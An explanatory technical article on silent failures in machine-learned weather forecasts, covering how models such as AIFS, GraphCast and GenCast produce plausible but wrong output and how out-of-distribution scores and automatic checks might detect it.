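# Detecting silent failures in machine-learned weather forecasts: out-of-distribution scores and monitors

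## How machine-learned forecasts are made, and what counts as a silent failure

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network that takes a description of the current atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later. It learns to do this from decades of past weather data, without a programmer writing in the equations of motion. Since 2025, weather services have run such models every day alongside their older physics-based ones, because they are fast and, on many measures, more accurate. But the network returns a complete set of weather maps for any input of the right shape, and nothing in its calculations distinguishes a good set from a bad one.

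A silent failure is a forecast that is badly wrong but looks normal and comes with no warning. One way to look for such failures is to compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is meant to rise as a case becomes less like the model's training data. A monitor is any automatic check that can raise an alarm about a model's input or output, whether or not it uses an OOD score.

### From observations to a forecast

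A forecast begins with measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026). After quality control, it makes around 60 million of them available to its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

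Satellites detect radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be worked out, and some regions have few observations of any kind. ECMWF fills the gaps by data assimilation, which combines the new observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, cite earlier work on data assimilation which found that systematic errors of the physics model pass into the analysis where observations are sparse.

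ECMWF's machine-learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its simplest version, AIFS Single, computes the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current analysis and the one from six hours before. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes this state as wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, plus a set of surface and soil variables, on a grid of roughly 30 km. For longer forecasts, the model uses its output as its next input, a process called roll-out. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

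During roll-out, an error in the first step becomes part of the input to all the later ones, but only if it is in a variable that is fed back into the model. Rain and cloud cover are outputs only, so a wrong rainfall total doesn't affect the rest of the run, whereas a wrong soil moisture value does.

Forecasters mostly see products made from the raw output, such as charts, time series for a town, or the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. The raw output is far too large to inspect, so any check on all of it has to be automatic. The variables listed in ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*, the page for the current ensemble version, come to more than a hundred maps per six-hour step. With 51 forecasts per run and 60 steps to reach day 15, each run produces over 300,000 maps, and there are four runs a day.

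### What the models learned from

Nearly all these models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather with one fixed system, so a change between 1985 and 2015 reflects the weather or the observing network rather than a software upgrade. Moldovan and colleagues trained AIFS Single v1.1 on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 to predict the state six hours ahead.

A second, shorter round of training, known as fine-tuning, used ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2022, with roll-outs of up to 72 hours. These analyses differ slightly from ERA5 and are the model's input in daily use.

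AIFS Single is a deterministic model, so it gives one forecast for each starting state. It is trained to minimise squared error, which favours smooth fields because a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place adds more error than a blurred one. An ensemble model gives many forecasts. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how AIFS ENS adds random noise in the middle part of the network, so that each new random seed yields another possible outcome. ECMWF runs 50 members from slightly altered starting states and one from the unaltered analysis. The ensemble spread, which is how much the members differ, serves as a measure of uncertainty that a single deterministic forecast doesn't provide.

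By late 2026 several weather services run systems of this kind. Besides ECMWF's two, the United States agency NOAA operates three: AIGFS, its ensemble AIGEFS, and HGEFS, a hybrid of machine-learned and physics-based forecasting. AIGFS is a fine-tuned version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. Canada's model, GEML, also builds on GraphCast's code, according to slides by Separovic. The Canadian service uses GEML to gently steer a physics-based model towards GEML's large-scale pattern, while the physics still determines the smaller features that matter for heavy rain (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026). Germany's model, AICON, launched in March 2026, according to DWD's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026). Britain's Met Office still bases its forecasts and severe weather warnings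 on physics-based models and is assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 in research trials, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*.

All the operational systems with a published starting procedure depend on an analysis from a physics-based system. ECMWF has an experimental prototype that instead forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of observations.

### Four tests for a silent failure

A forecast counts as a silent failure if it meets all four of these conditions.

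1. The run completes. Every step finishes and the files go out with no error message.
2. The fields look plausible. Neither a forecaster nor a simple range check would find anything odd in them.
3. The error exceeds a tolerance that the user stated beforehand, for a given variable, place and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).
4. Nothing warned the user. No alarm went off, the ensemble was not wide, and no published error figure would have led anyone to expect a miss of that size.

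The third condition makes the definition depend on the user. A wind forecast that is 4 m/s too low may cost an electricity trader a lot of money but not matter to a farmer, so the same forecast can be a silent failure for one and adequate for the other. Studies need a single label per forecast, so each has to pick a threshold, and its results hold for that threshold.

Work on language models has produced similar definitions. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) call a software agent's run a silent failure when it misses its goal without producing an error or crash. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) defines a silent failure as a wrong answer with a confidence measure of 0.65 or higher. Weather forecasting needs elements of both definitions, because ensemble forecasts come with a stated confidence and deterministic forecasts do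 not.

Several other kinds of bad forecast don't count as silent failures because they fail one of the tests. A crash, for example, fails the first test. The centre knows it has happened and can fall back on the previous run.

Visibly impossible output does not meet the second condition for a silent failure. The version of AIFS that preceded the operational one often forecast negative rainfall, and in places it forecast more rain from convection (showers and thunderstorms) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues removed both faults by building limits into the network's last layer. Other oddities remained, and ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unphysical temperatures beneath the Andes late in the forecast.

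A fault that is obvious in dry weather can become a silent failure when it rains. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* documents a case in which the model forecast rain day after day at the same few grid points, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia. The false amounts were commonly 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. These spots were easy to see on a map when the weather was settled and the sky clear. When a weather system passed over, the false rain also seemed to be added to the real rain, and ECMWF found it harder to detect with certainty. ECMWF traced the fault to a spurious link between soil moisture and rainfall, cut the weight of soil moisture in training by a factor of 100, and put the corrected model into service on 31 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

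A forecast that is wrong but conveys its uncertainty does not meet the fourth test for a silent failure. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that both of ECMWF's ensembles underestimated the peak amounts, AIFS ENS more than the physics-based one. But both had given users an early indication that an extreme event was possible.

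The hardest case is error that no forecaster could have avoided. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Counting only the model's own errors would require separating them from this unavoidable part, and Vonich and Hakim's experiments suggest that nobody can do that cleanly, even in hindsight.

An earlier study by the same group adjusted GraphCast's starting states until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average over 732 start dates. The same adjusted states helped a different model, Pangu-Weather, much less, with the average improvement peaking at 21% on day 4. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than for errors in the starting states. The new study left the starting state unchanged and adjusted the model's weights instead, with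 about the same improvement. Requiring every change to the starting state to help both models brought the two into much closer agreement, but this method also works only once the later weather is known.

The definition therefore depends on how large the error was and whether anyone had warning of it, whatever the cause. Ordinary growth of error with lead time falls under the fourth test, since users can learn what to expect from published error statistics. The United States, for instance, has had public pages since June 2026 that show how its machine-learned models perform against observations, as the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced. A typical day-ten error is therefore not a silent failure, but an error far outside the usual range is one if the forecast gave no sign of it, even if chaos caused it.

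### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Machine-learned models tend to do best on data like their training data, so distribution shift, a change in the data, is a natural place to look for problems. Two kinds matter here, where *x* is the model's input, the starting state, and *y* is the weather that follows. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define covariate shift as a change in *p(x)*, the distribution of inputs, while *p(y|x)*, the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. In operations, this is more commonly called data drift. In the second kind, concept drift, *p(y|x)* changes while *p(x)* stays the same.

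Examples of data drift are easy to find in weather forecasting. An upgrade of the IFS changes the analyses that AIFS starts from. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that one such upgrade raised the older AIFS version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. It can happen even though the laws of physics stay the same, if something outside the input changes. The inputs of AIFS ENS include no measure of volcanic dust or carbon dioxide. After a very large eruption, two starting states with identical inputs could lead to different temperatures, depending on how much sunlight the dust blocks. The relation can also change when a centre alters how it computes the "true" temperature it checks forecasts against.

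A monitor can detect data drift from the inputs before the forecast goes out. Pure concept drift doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, so it can be detected only from the forecast errors, once the outcomes are known.

Errors also occur without drift. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model's structure or training can make it perform poorly even on inputs much like its training data. A forecast can therefore be accurate or inaccurate whether its input is familiar or unfamiliar.

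| | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary winter low crosses the Atlantic and arrives where the forecast put it (invented example) | Storm Ciarán, November 2023: good track, but winds much too weak |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Unseasonable heat in France, 30 April 2025: temperatures a day ahead close to those observed | A tropical cyclone stronger than any in the training data, forecast as a moderate one (invented example) |

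Two of the cases in the table are real. One is Storm Ciarán, which brought record low pressure and severe winds to the United Kingdom and Europe. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of the storm in which machine-learned models generally got the track and large-scale structure right but could not capture the strength of the winds. Storms that form in a similar way are common in ERA5, so little about this one marked it as unusual. In the other case, from France, AIFS ENS came closer to the observed temperatures than the physics-based ensemble did, according to Lang and Magnusson. This case's classification in the table is less certain because it is based on the date, not on a measured distance from the training data.

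An OOD score can at best show whether a forecast belongs in the familiar or unfamiliar row of this table, but the user wants to know whether the forecast is wrong, which is the column. A perfect detector of unfamiliar weather would probably have flagged the French heat but not Ciarán. Such a score is useful only if forecasts fail much more often in unfamiliar weather than in familiar weather, and that has to be measured.

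### Measuring the error, once the truth is in

Verifying a forecast means comparing it with what happened, so the last step of a ten-day forecast cannot be checked for ten days. At four runs a day, a centre issues forty more forecasts in that time, and users have already acted on the first one, for example by moving ships or buying electricity. The early steps can be checked sooner, but an accurate first day does not guarantee an accurate tenth. A timely warning therefore has to rely on what is available when the forecast is issued: the input, the model's output and internal values, other forecasts for the same period, and the record of past cases.

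A forecast's score depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS can look worse than the physics-based ensemble at short lead times when IFS analyses serve as the truth, but not when measurements from weather stations and balloons do.

The most common error measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Over *N* grid points, with forecast values $\hat{x}_i$, true values $x_i$, and weights $a_i$ that average 1 and allow for the smaller grid cells near the poles, it is

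$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}.$$

GraphCast is trained to minimise nearly the same measure that is later used to evaluate it. The formula in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) shows that its training loss uses the same squared differences, with extra weights for variables and levels. Bröcker and colleagues ask whether this is circular, and they want verification to cover physical realism as well.

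A large regional error can also have little effect on the global RMSE. Suppose a temperature forecast has a global RMSE of 2.0 K, and then is off by 20 K over an area the size of Spain, about a thousandth of the Earth's surface. The global RMSE rises only to 2.1 K. Anyone looking for silent failures therefore has to compute errors for the region and variable that the user cares about.

RMSE judges a single forecast, or the average of an ensemble. To judge the whole ensemble, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In words, it is the average distance between the members and the observed value, minus half the average distance between the members themselves. For *M* members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and observed value *y*,

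$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i - x_j|.$$

A lower CRPS is better, and with one member the score is the absolute error. Suppose three members forecast 8, 10 and 12 °C. If the temperature is 14 °C, the ensemble's CRPS is about 3.1, against 4 for a single forecast of 10 °C. The ensemble scores better here because its members are spread out. If the temperature is exactly 10 °C, that spread makes its score worse, at about 0.4 against a perfect 0 for the single forecast. Over many forecasts, the ensemble with the best expected score is the one whose probabilities match how often each outcome occurs.

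## How a forecast can look right and be wrong

Plausible-looking errors have several sources. Deterministic models trained on squared error tend to predict an average of the possible outcomes, which is often a state that cannot occur. Errors can also build up during roll-out, small-scale detail may not follow from the dynamics, and variables may be inconsistent with one another. A forecaster could see signs of only some of these problems on a chart.

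### Averaging over possible outcomes

Let *x* be the starting state and *Y* the wind that follows at some place. The analysis doesn't fix every detail of the atmosphere, so several values of *Y* are possible for the same *x*. Call their average, the conditional mean, $m = E[Y \mid x]$. For any single forecast *c*, the expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-c)^2 \mid x] = E[(Y-m)^2 \mid x] + 2(m-c)\,E[Y-m \mid x] + (m-c)^2.$$

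The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean average out. The first term is the variance of the weather itself, which no forecast can change. That leaves $(m-c)^2$, which is smallest when *c* equals *m*. With enough data and a large enough network, squared-error training therefore leads the forecast to the conditional mean. This holds for every variable at every grid point, so the whole forecast map is an average of possible maps.

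Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal odds. Wind speed will be 30 m/s in the town it hits and 10 m/s in the other. A forecast of the conditional mean gives 20 m/s in both towns, which cannot happen. It is always off by 10 m/s in each town, so its RMSE is 10 m/s. A forecaster who commits to town A is exactly right half the time and off by 20 m/s in both towns the other half, for an RMSE of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14.1 m/s. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a misplaced storm counts against a model twice, once for the miss and once for the false alarm.

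The forecast with the better RMSE is worse for someone whose roof comes off at 25 m/s. It predicts 20 m/s, so it never predicts damage, while the committed forecast gets the damage right half the time. A 20 m/s wind is normal for a windy day, so the forecast wouldn't look odd on a chart.

The averaged forecast also breaks the physics. Kinetic energy per kilogram of air is half the square of the wind speed, which gives 450 J in one town and 50 J in the other, or 500 J together. The averaged forecast has 200 J in each, so a fifth of the energy is missing. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) puts this in general form. If every possible state *u* evolves according to a nonlinear law *N*, the average state evolves according to the same law plus a remainder,

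$$R = E[N(u)] - N(E[u]),$$

which is generally not zero. The average of several possible weather histories is then not itself a possible history.

The same preprint tests networks on a toy system that jumps at random between the values −1, 0 and 1. A network trained on squared error predicted that 0 would be followed by 0.75, a value the system never takes. In a version with 100 possible values, this kind of network had an RMSE of 0.579. A second network, which learned the probability of each possible next value, had nearly the same RMSE, 0.577, although only this network had learned how the system behaves.

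If real weather models average in this way, they should lose energy mainly at small scales, where the position of a feature is hardest to predict. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* found this loss in Pangu-Weather by splitting the wind field into waves of different lengths and measuring the energy in each, over ten days in July 2021. In the troposphere, the model matched ERA5 at large scales but had too little energy at wavelengths below about 1,000 km. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, which introduced Google DeepMind's ensemble model GenCast, reports that deterministic models trained on squared error give blurred forecasts that resemble an ensemble mean. The blur was worse in models such as GraphCast, which are trained on several forecast steps at once. That fits the derivation, since there are more possible outcomes to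 average over after three days than after six hours.

Averaging is probably not the only cause of weak extremes. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail* lists other explanations from the literature, including the scarcity of extremes in the training data and the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns before fine ones. For Storm Ciarán, it cites a shortfall in peak wind of 8 to 9 m/s relative to the IFS.

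Averaging visibly blurs a forecast, smoothing its contours, softening its fronts and weakening its peaks. An experienced forecaster can recognise the blur and expect stronger winds than the forecast shows. But every deterministic forecast of this type is blurred at long lead times, including the good ones, so blur is little help in identifying which forecast is about to fail.

### Error that feeds on itself

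In a roll-out, each step inherits the error of the step before and adds some of its own. To a first approximation,

$$e_{k+1} \approx g\,e_k + \delta,$$

where $e_k$ is the error after *k* steps, *g* is the factor by which the atmosphere (or the model's version of it) amplifies an existing error, and $\delta$ is the new error. Take a model that adds 0.05 K per step, always in the same direction. Without amplification, the error after the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast is 2 K. If existing errors also grow by 5% per step, it is 6 K.

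This formula leaves out a second effect. The network learned from analyses and reanalyses, but from the third step onwards the weather fields that AIFS Single takes as input are entirely its own output. If those fields are smoother or noisier than any real analysis, the input is unfamiliar to the model, and the error it adds at each step may grow too. An OOD score for the starting state cannot detect this, because that state may have been ordinary, so a monitor would have to score the later steps as well.

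Fang and Mengaldo (2025), in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, found that errors depended on the day being forecast, and not just on how much error had accumulated over the forecast's steps. They examined sea-level pressure over a region from India to the western Pacific in Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecasts for 2020, with a new forecast started every day and run for 40 steps. They plotted the errors on a grid of start date against step number, on which all forecasts for the same moment lie along one slanted line. The large errors lined up along such lines, which shows that certain days were hard to forecast whether the forecast began one day or several days earlier.

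The pattern was clearest in an error measure that Fang and Mengaldo introduce, based on the "local dimension" of a weather state. To compute the dimension, they find the 2% of past states that most resemble the given one. The dimension is low if a few of these are much closer than the rest, and high if all are about equally far away. A high dimension indicates that the weather around that state can vary in many independent ways. The error is the difference in dimension between the forecast state and the state that occurred. Fang and Mengaldo single out six states with high errors, most of which had several low-pressure areas at once, and suggest that the errors are linked to multiple cyclones.

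Fang and Mengaldo offer two possible reasons for the larger errors in high-dimensional states. Such states may be inherently less predictable, or they may be rare in the training data. An OOD score could help detect rare states but not inherently unpredictable ones, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. It also covers only one variable, one region and one year. A forecast centre couldn't simply use the dimension as an alarm, because the true value is known only afterwards and the dimension of the forecast states was generally too low.

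Much longer roll-outs show what happens when the process runs its course. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for two years from 1 January 2021, or 2,920 six-hour steps. They sort the failures into blow-up, where extreme values grow exponentially, drift, and loss of the seasons. These are the times at which some of the models began to blow up:

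| Model | First variable to blow up | Day |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | Near-surface temperature and wind, sea-level pressure | 8 |
| FuXi | Near-surface wind | 10 |
| AIFS | Height of the 500 hPa pressure surface | 16 |
| GenCast | Height of the 500 hPa pressure surface | 71 |
| GraphCast | Height of the 500 hPa pressure surface | 274 |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora, SFNO, DLESyM | None in two years | – |

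The AIFS figure falls just after the 15 days for which ECMWF runs its ensemble, and Lehmann and colleagues saw blow-up sooner in the probabilistic version of AIFS than in the deterministic one. A blow-up is eventually easy to see, but Pangu-Weather's failure was harder to notice because its values stayed within bounds while the model settled into a state that no longer changed with the seasons.

In GraphCast and AIFS, excess energy appeared first at the smallest scales and spread to larger ones. The researchers then added random noise as strong as each variable's normal variability to the starting fields. GraphCast's error grew exponentially from early on, but Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and produced realistic weather.

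That stability may make silent failures harder to detect. Aurora produced realistic forecasts even when the researchers gave it a picture of a cat as its starting state. In another test, they gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January with the date of 1 June, and within days both models were forecasting temperatures typical of June. A model that pulls any input back towards normal weather is less likely to crash, but its output will also look normal when the input was nonsense.

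The visible signs of roll-out error range from obvious to absent. Runaway values and grainy patches are the obvious ones, though patches can be small. Some artefacts in GraphCast's near-surface wind covered too little area to show up in Lehmann and colleagues' energy spectra. When a low-pressure system drifts 800 km off course in a stable model, the forecast shows no visible sign of the error.

### Detail that the dynamics did not produce

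Generative models avoid the blur by producing one possible outcome at a time. GenCast, a diffusion model, starts from a field of random noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by the two preceding weather states, until a weather map remains. As in AIFS ENS, different noise gives a different map. According to *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the maps are sharp, and their energy at each scale closely matches ERA5 at lead times of 1 and 15 days.

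A forecast can have the right amount of small-scale energy in the wrong form. *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast forecasts from throughout 2021 with those of ECMWF's physics-based model, run both as a single high-resolution forecast and as an ensemble. It examines the wind at 300 hPa, roughly the height of the jet stream. GenCast did well at the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, but not at the mesoscale, below about 400 km. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article on Springer Nature's research blog, describes the work in more detail.

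Three findings suggested noise in GenCast's forecasts. First, energy at the smallest scales fell over the course of the physics-based forecasts, as it should, but in GenCast it slowly rose. From the first step, GenCast's energy spectrum also levelled off at small scales, where it should keep falling. Second, in GenCast's mesoscale, the part of the wind that swirls was as strong as the part that flows together or apart, as it would be in random noise. Third, maps of how sharply the wind's energy changes from place to place showed thin, crisp lines along the edges of the jet stream in ERA5 and the physics-based forecasts, but a pattern like television static in GenCast.

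Kim suspects that the flat spectrum comes from the noise GenCast uses to build its forecasts. The team found the same spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. GenCast and AIFS ENS version 1, which both use noise with no relation between neighbouring points, also gained small-scale energy over time in its test. FourCastNet 3, whose noise varies smoothly in space, had a smaller problem. NeuralGCM, a hybrid with a physics-based core, lost small-scale energy as expected, though it started with too little. The comparison uses a single start date, and the four models differ in much besides their noise, so it is suggestive at best. Chen and colleagues also found the total energy at each scale fairly realistic, whereas Kim and colleagues found a flattened spectrum.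 One reason may be that Chen's group put all forecasts on a coarser grid, which removes wavelengths below about 220 km.

Ordinary scores miss this problem for three reasons. First, the mesoscale holds very little of the wind's energy, so even a large relative error there barely changes the RMSE. Where the spectrum falls with the cube of the wavenumber, a wave ten times shorter has a thousandth of the energy. Second, the noise differs between members, so it mostly cancels in the ensemble mean. Third, forecasters usually compute the CRPS separately at each grid point, so it doesn't measure whether neighbouring points form a front or a random speckle.

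This noise doesn't affect a forecast of where the jet stream will be next Thursday, but it could make wind shear calculated along the jet's edge from a single ensemble member badly wrong. The noise is hard to see on an ordinary chart of wind or pressure, and becomes clear only on a map of differences between neighbouring points. It can also be mistaken for a realistic spread of outcomes. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) found that the fast growth of tiny errors in some models was numerical noise, which in some cases depended on the type of processor.

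### Variables that do not fit together

Away from the equator and well above the ground, wind and pressure are closely linked. The wind blows roughly along the lines of equal pressure, at a speed set by how closely they are packed. In terms of the height *Z* of a pressure surface, this geostrophic wind is

$$v_g = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta Z}{\Delta x},$$

where *g* here is gravity and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, about 0.0001 per second at mid-latitudes. If the surface drops by 100 m over 500 km, the wind should be about 20 m/s. A forecast with that slope and a wind of 10 m/s has two unremarkable maps that contradict each other. Kasteleyn and colleagues give the example of a deep low without the strong circulating winds that should go with it.

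A standard training loss does not directly prevent a forecast's wind and pressure from being inconsistent. GraphCast's loss, for example, has no term that compares the two. The network learns the relationship between them only because it holds in the training data. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail* cites ECMWF work on Pangu-Weather in which wind and pressure became less consistent as lead time increased.

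Averaging explains only part of the mismatch between wind and pressure. The geostrophic relation between them is linear, so an average of states that satisfy it also satisfies it. Around a tight cyclone, however, the balance also includes the square of the wind speed. The square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares, so an averaged cyclone has weaker winds than would balance its pressure field. Elsewhere, a mismatch must have another cause, such as a network that smooths wind more than pressure.

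The linear case also shows how a forecast can pass a consistency check and still fail. Suppose a low will pass either just north of a town, bringing a westerly gale, or just south of it, bringing an easterly gale. If the forecast is the average of the two, the winds cancel and it shows calm air at the centre of a broad low. The forecast wind and pressure agree perfectly, but the town will get a gale whichever way the low passes.

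A forecaster would have to compare two maps to notice a mismatch. Even a mismatch doesn't prove a fault, because real winds depart from the geostrophic value, especially in storms. *WP-MIP* (2026), which describes a project to compare machine-learned, hybrid and physics-based models, uses the term "falsification" for testing whether a forecast is a possible state of the atmosphere. A forecast with negative rainfall obviously fails such a test. A subtler test is whether the forecast's energy budget closes, and *WP-MIP* notes that even established physics-based models have trouble closing theirs.

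### Is "hallucination" a useful word?

People use "hallucination" for several different things in weather forecasting. Early in 2026, an office of the US National Weather Service posted a forecast map with invented towns in Idaho, including "Whata Bod". Ars Technica's *The weather and climate science AI revolution isn't revolutionary* (2026) points out that the map was an AI-generated picture for social media, unrelated to the forecast model. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) uses "hallucination" to mean untrustworthy output from generative models, and calls for new ways to test how realistic these models are.

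*PhysXAI* (Mahapatra and Raj, 2026) formally defines a "physical hallucination" by how far a forecast violates a physical law, compared with reference data. A forecast qualifies if its violation is above the 95th percentile and its error is below the model's median, or if its violation is above the 99.9th percentile, whatever the error. This is nearly the reverse of a silent failure. The definition includes an accurate forecast with a moderate violation but excludes a physically consistent one that puts a hurricane in the wrong country. Oddly, a forecast with a violation at the 97th percentile stops being a hallucination if its error rises above the median.

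The philosopher Rathkopf (2025) comes closer to what forecasters worry about in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, which defines a "corrosive hallucination" as an error that misleads people in their conclusions or decisions and that no existing method can anticipate. Blur doesn't qualify, because its cause and direction are well known. GenCast's mesoscale noise might have qualified before Kim and colleagues described it, but it fits the definition less well now that users know where to expect it.

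Of the mechanisms above, only invented detail fits the everyday sense of "hallucination" well. An averaged forecast has too little detail, and a displaced low after a long roll-out is an ordinary forecast error of a kind that physics-based models also make. Using one word for all of them would hide the fact that they need different checks. For example, Rathkopf argues that GenCast's ensemble makes hallucinations manageable because they differ from run to run and so stand out as unstable. That can work for a spurious storm that appears in two of 50 members, but not for the mesoscale noise, which is present in all of them.

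## Weather outside the training record

The faults described so far can spoil a forecast of ordinary weather. To test whether forecasts fail more often in unfamiliar weather, researchers have removed storms from the training data, started models from conditions in other climates, and checked forecasts of weather that broke local records. Removing storms has given fairly clear results. Researchers disagree about the record-breaking cases, and much of the disagreement is about how to score forecasts of rare events.

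### A model that had never seen a strong hurricane

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most tightly controlled experiment. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. To create one artificially, the researchers trained the model FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, without any sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed nearly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept.

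Each version was trained five times from different random weights and tested on the 20 category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. Each trained model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different analyses, giving 255 forecasts per storm and version.

Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in September 2023. When the training data included strong storms, almost all the forecasts took Lee's central pressure below 970 hPa, which corresponds to category 5 in ERA5, though about a day late. When strong storms were left out, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have seen a category 3 hurricane and no sign that it could become stronger.

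The results for the other storms were similar. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the model's training data, the model weakened it towards the intensities in that data. Yet this version did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of the strong ones, so its ordinary verification scores would not have revealed the problem.

Two more versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both forecast strong storms in that basin much better than the version trained with no strong storms at all. They forecast that every test storm would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. In 3 of the 13 western Pacific cases, the forecasts were about as good as those of the model trained on all the data. FourCastNet evidently applied what it had learned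 from storms in one basin to storms in another.

The model trained on only part of the data could not apply what it had learned from winter storms outside the tropics to tropical cyclones, although many of those winter storms have pressures below 988 hPa. Wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. An OOD score that checked only whether the pressure lay within the global training range would have passed every one of these failed forecasts. A check on the balance between wind and pressure would not have distinguished them either, because even the model trained on all the data got that balance wrong within about 200 km of the storm's centre.

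The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly because they learn in a similar way, but did not retrain them, which would be expensive. *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable test for rain over western Europe, in which one of two otherwise similar models was trained without the heaviest amounts.

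### Dubai, April 2024

On 16 April 2024, the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest rain on record. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the wettest station and 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain there. In ERA5, which averages rainfall over larger areas, the peak around Dubai was 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training data.

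GraphCast and AIFS nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead, at the right time and place. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, consider two explanations. In extrapolation, the model predicts a stronger storm from the weaker ones around Dubai in its training data. In translocation, the training data include equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, and the model applies what it learned from them.

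The evidence favours translocation. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, and the training data contain many such cyclones between 20°N and 50°N with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The researchers also measured how GraphCast's and AIFS's rain forecasts for Dubai respond to small changes in the input elsewhere. Even for a single six-hour step, the forecasts were sensitive to changes from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. The networks could therefore use distant information, but this does not show that they learned from distant storms. A fine-tuning experiment with an altered training set also pointed to translocation. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would settle the question, but it would take too much computing.

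GraphCast underpredicted rainfall even in the strongest storms within its training range, which suggests that it cannot extrapolate to stronger ones. The researchers tested it on the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which peaked at about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Its five-day forecasts gave between 30 and 60 mm.

The model FuXi forecast about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days before the storm but 44 mm one day before. The storm was equally unfamiliar to the model in both cases, so rarity is probably not the only reason the five-day forecast was low. Forecasts blur more as lead time grows, which probably lowered the five-day figure.

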